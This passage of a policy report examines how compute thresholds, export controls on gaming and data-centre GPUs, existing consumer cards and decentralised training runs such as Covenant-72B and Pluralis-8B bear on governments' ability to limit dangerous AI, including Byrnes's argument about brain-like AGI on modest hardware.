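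The growing number of large models also puts pressure on compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10²⁶ training operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2030 projections range from 61 in the cautious scenario to 528 in the aggressive one. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it will cover even more models. A regulator with a fixed staff will want to raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, even as small models below it become more capable.

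### What happened when export rules covered gaming cards

The American limit of 4,800, in force since October 2023, also covers chips sold for games. Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its best gaming card, scored about 5,300. Nvidia stopped selling it in China and by the end of December had announced a replacement, the RTX 4090 D, which had 11% fewer processing cores and scored about 4,700.

For someone running a language model at home, the two cards are almost the same. Both have 24 GB of memory, which they read at about 1,000 GB a second. A model that takes up 20 GB can therefore generate at most 50 tokens a second on either card.

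The rule concerned data centres more than home users, since a company could otherwise have built a training cluster from gaming cards. But it didn't fully prevent gaming chips from being adapted for servers. Workshops in China took the chips off 4090 gaming boards, mounted them on cards designed for servers, and later sold versions with 48 GB of memory.

Nvidia did the same with the next generation. Its first RTX 5090 for China had less computing power but kept the full 32 GB of memory. After the US began restricting chips with fast memory in 2025, Nvidia released a second version with 24 GB of memory that runs at about 1,340 GB a second instead of 1,800. The second version affects home users more. A 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight still fits, but it generates at most 67 tokens a second instead of 90 and leaves 4 GB for working memory instead of 12.

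A government that wanted to limit private use would therefore do better with a rule on memory. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that export controls give more weight to memory speed, though as a way to limit large-scale training. But export rules apply only to sales abroad, so they never stopped someone in Ohio from buying the full RTX 5090.

### The cards already in private hands

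Nobody has published a reliable count of the privately owned graphics cards that can run a capable model, and Kryś and colleagues say policymakers still need an estimate of consumer computing power. The games platform Steam had about 132 million monthly users in 2021, and roughly 1% of the computers in its voluntary surveys in 2025 had an RTX 4090. If the surveys are representative, Steam users own roughly 1.3 million of these cards.

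The true number of capable machines is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out the RTX 5090, the older RTX 3090 (which also has 24 GB), Apple computers with large memories, and cards that people bought only for AI. An attacker would need at most a handful of these machines to run one of Puri's campaigns.

These cards also last a long time. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, write that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100 chips, mostly because of faults in the chips or their memory. That is one interruption per chip for every 2,100 days, or nearly six years, of continuous use, and not every interruption means that a chip is beyond repair. Gaming cards may be less robust, but their owners seldom run them day and night. The V100s that Puri found on eBay were of a design almost nine years old.

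If governments stopped all sales of new cards tomorrow and a tenth of the remaining cards failed each year, 35% of the 1.3 million, or about 450,000, would still work after ten years. A 24 GB card can never hold more than 48 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, but developers keep making models of a given size more capable, so the surviving cards would run better models than they do now.

A government could try to register or buy back existing cards, but it would have trouble finding owners who did not cooperate. It could not identify them by their electricity use, since an RTX 5090 draws less than 600 watts, about as much as a small electric heater.

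### Why distant computers train slowly

Chip controls would also be somewhat less effective at limiting training if private owners could pool their cards to train new models. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of spreading a training run. In *distributed* training, one company coordinates several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. This helps large companies find enough electricity. In *decentralised* training, many independent owners contribute machines over the internet with no central body in charge, so models could be trained without a large company.

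The obstacle to both is communication. During training, each chip works out from its share of the text how the weights should change, and all the chips must combine their results before continuing. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says they combine results several times a second. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham and colleagues, while home connections carry at most a few hundred megabits a second, thousands of times less.

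Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for DeepSeek's V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, if each participant uploaded at 60 megabits a second. Every update sends and receives a 32-bit number for each weight:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

Training took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last more than 5,000 years.

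Engineers have found several ways to send less:

- **Fewer exchanges.** Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, and the sites then average their changes. This cuts the traffic up to 500-fold with a small loss of quality.
- **Smaller messages.** Each site sends only the largest changes, in fewer bits, and saves the remainder for a later message.
- **Splitting the model.** Each machine holds only some of the layers and passes compressed results to the next, so a card with little memory can take part.

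These savings reduce the quality of the trained model. Epoch AI notes that going from one site to eight reduces it about as much as losing a third of the computing power. By simple extrapolation, a run with 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as a data centre to train an equally good model.

### The largest decentralised runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described what was then the largest decentralised training run. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion). At least 70 participants joined at some point, and an average of about 17 contributed to each update. They compressed their messages more than 146-fold, so after every 20 minutes of training they spent only 70 seconds exchanging results over ordinary internet connections.

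Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips under export controls, so none of them used a home computer. The finished model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, and Llama 2 scored 65.6%. That was respectable for the method but far behind the best models of 2026.

The best demonstration with consumer hardware is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. The run continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It was 63% as efficient as a data centre with H100 chips.

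| Training run | Hardware | Operations | Share of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 2.6 × 10²² | One eighteenth |
| Covenant-72B | About 17 groups of at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Grok 4, xAI's model of 2025 | xAI's own data centre | Roughly 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 times |

The run on consumer cards was therefore nearly 20,000 times smaller than the one for Grok 4, and developers have kept building larger models since.

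Pluralis-8B was also only partly decentralised. The company ran a single service, called the Authorizer, that admitted each machine and assigned it to part of the model. A government could order the company to switch such a service off. But Avraham and colleagues say that training can work without the Authorizer, so a group that wanted to avoid the law might manage without a central service.

### Whether decentralised training will catch up

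Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, according to Epoch AI. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips.

Epoch AI's first comparison is with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, Folding@home did 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, comparable to GPT-4's training run. Kryś and colleagues, who count 280,000 graphics cards in the project, warn that AI training is a very different kind of work, so the figure is only a rough guide. The second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose owners have built about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips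 could pay for a frontier training run, but Bitcoin pays its participants, and an open model would need some similar way to reward contributors.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. But it could pass legal thresholds much sooner. If the computation used in decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, a run would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about spring 2027. There might be no single company responsible for such a run.

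*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic about what this means for regulators, warning that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier decentralised run, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so an outsider monitoring the network would have little to notice. Such methods could also complicate the American rule of November 2026, which adds up the capacity of linked data centres, because officials would have to decide whether sites that exchange a compressed file every half hour count as linked.

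Kryś and colleagues answer that these methods change where the chips can be without reducing the number needed. Large companies can adopt any improvement too, and they have more chips to use it with. Export controls should therefore remain useful against developers who need large numbers of advanced chips, wherever they put them.

Post-training may move out of data centres before pretraining does. In one common method, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Separate machines can write the attempts with little communication between them. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to further train a 32-billion-parameter open model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the original, so the result is not yet very alarming. But the approach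 would let a scattered group improve a downloaded model without paying to build one from scratch.

### Byrnes's argument about modest hardware

All these estimates assume that powerful AI will keep needing vast amounts of computing. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks a different kind of algorithm could change that. He told Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that he expects language models to stop improving before they become truly dangerous. He thinks the threat will come from "brain-like AGI", meaning systems that learn roughly as a human brain does. One part of such a system would choose actions, while another would learn to predict how well things will turn out.

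In a 2025 essay, Byrnes argued that a very capable AI system might need only modest hardware. His main evidence is the brain, which uses about 20 watts and learns to do science from a few decades of experience, with far less text than a language model is trained on. If evolution produced an algorithm that efficient, researchers might find one too, and a small group could then build such a system without a large data centre.

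In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not enough to match the human brain, though he thought the figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Perhaps ten good gaming cards can sustain that rate. Twenty years of human experience at that rate comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than training Covenant-72B took. A single gaming card sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 200 years to do that much, but a thousand cards would need less than three months if they could share the work perfectly.

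So even on Byrnes's assumptions, people might be able to run such a system at home well before they can train one there. Someone would probably train it on a larger cluster first, and the danger on private computers would come from the finished model file.

One objection is that a gaming card may have too little memory. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 3,000 gaming cards. Byrnes's supporters can answer that a program needs to reproduce only what the connections do, which might take much less space, though nobody knows how much less.

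A second objection is that evolution shaped what an infant finds easy to learn over hundreds of millions of years, so researchers may need a great deal of computing for experiments before they discover an equivalent design. The companies with the most chips can run the most experiments, so they would have a good chance of finding the algorithm first. They could then run it on a far larger scale than anyone at home.

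Language models also kept improving through 2026, so the plateau that Byrnes predicts has not arrived. His point about hardware could still be true, even if language models become dangerous first. But the brain shows only that an efficient algorithm is possible, not when someone will discover one, and a government can hardly base a chip policy on an algorithm that nobody has described in detail.

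### Which dangers chip controls can delay

The effect of chip controls depends on how much computing a harmful project needs at one time:

| Danger | Hardware needed | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| A new frontier model with abilities nobody has had before | Thousands of advanced chips for months | Can delay developers who are subject to the controls |
| Thousands of attacks at once, drone swarms or mass surveillance | Many chips, for as long as the activity lasts | Can limit the scale |
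| A private copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 | About 16 data-centre chips | Raise the cost, but rented or smuggled chips are enough |
| Removing a small model's safeguards | One or two chips for hours or less | Almost none |
| Fraud, disinformation or fake images from small models | One to ten old chips | None on cards people already own |
| A brain-like algorithm | Unknown | Might delay the research, but could fail once the algorithm exists |

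Puri accepts the second row, where more computing directly means more harm. But he points out that scale is a poor measure of some other dangers, since designing one deadly pathogen with an AI model may take very little computing.

Chip controls can still indirectly affect which models are available to run on home computers. If a shortage of chips held up Moonshot AI's next model by nine months, a small version trained on its outputs would arrive later too. That would delay the danger only if no other developer published an equally capable model first.
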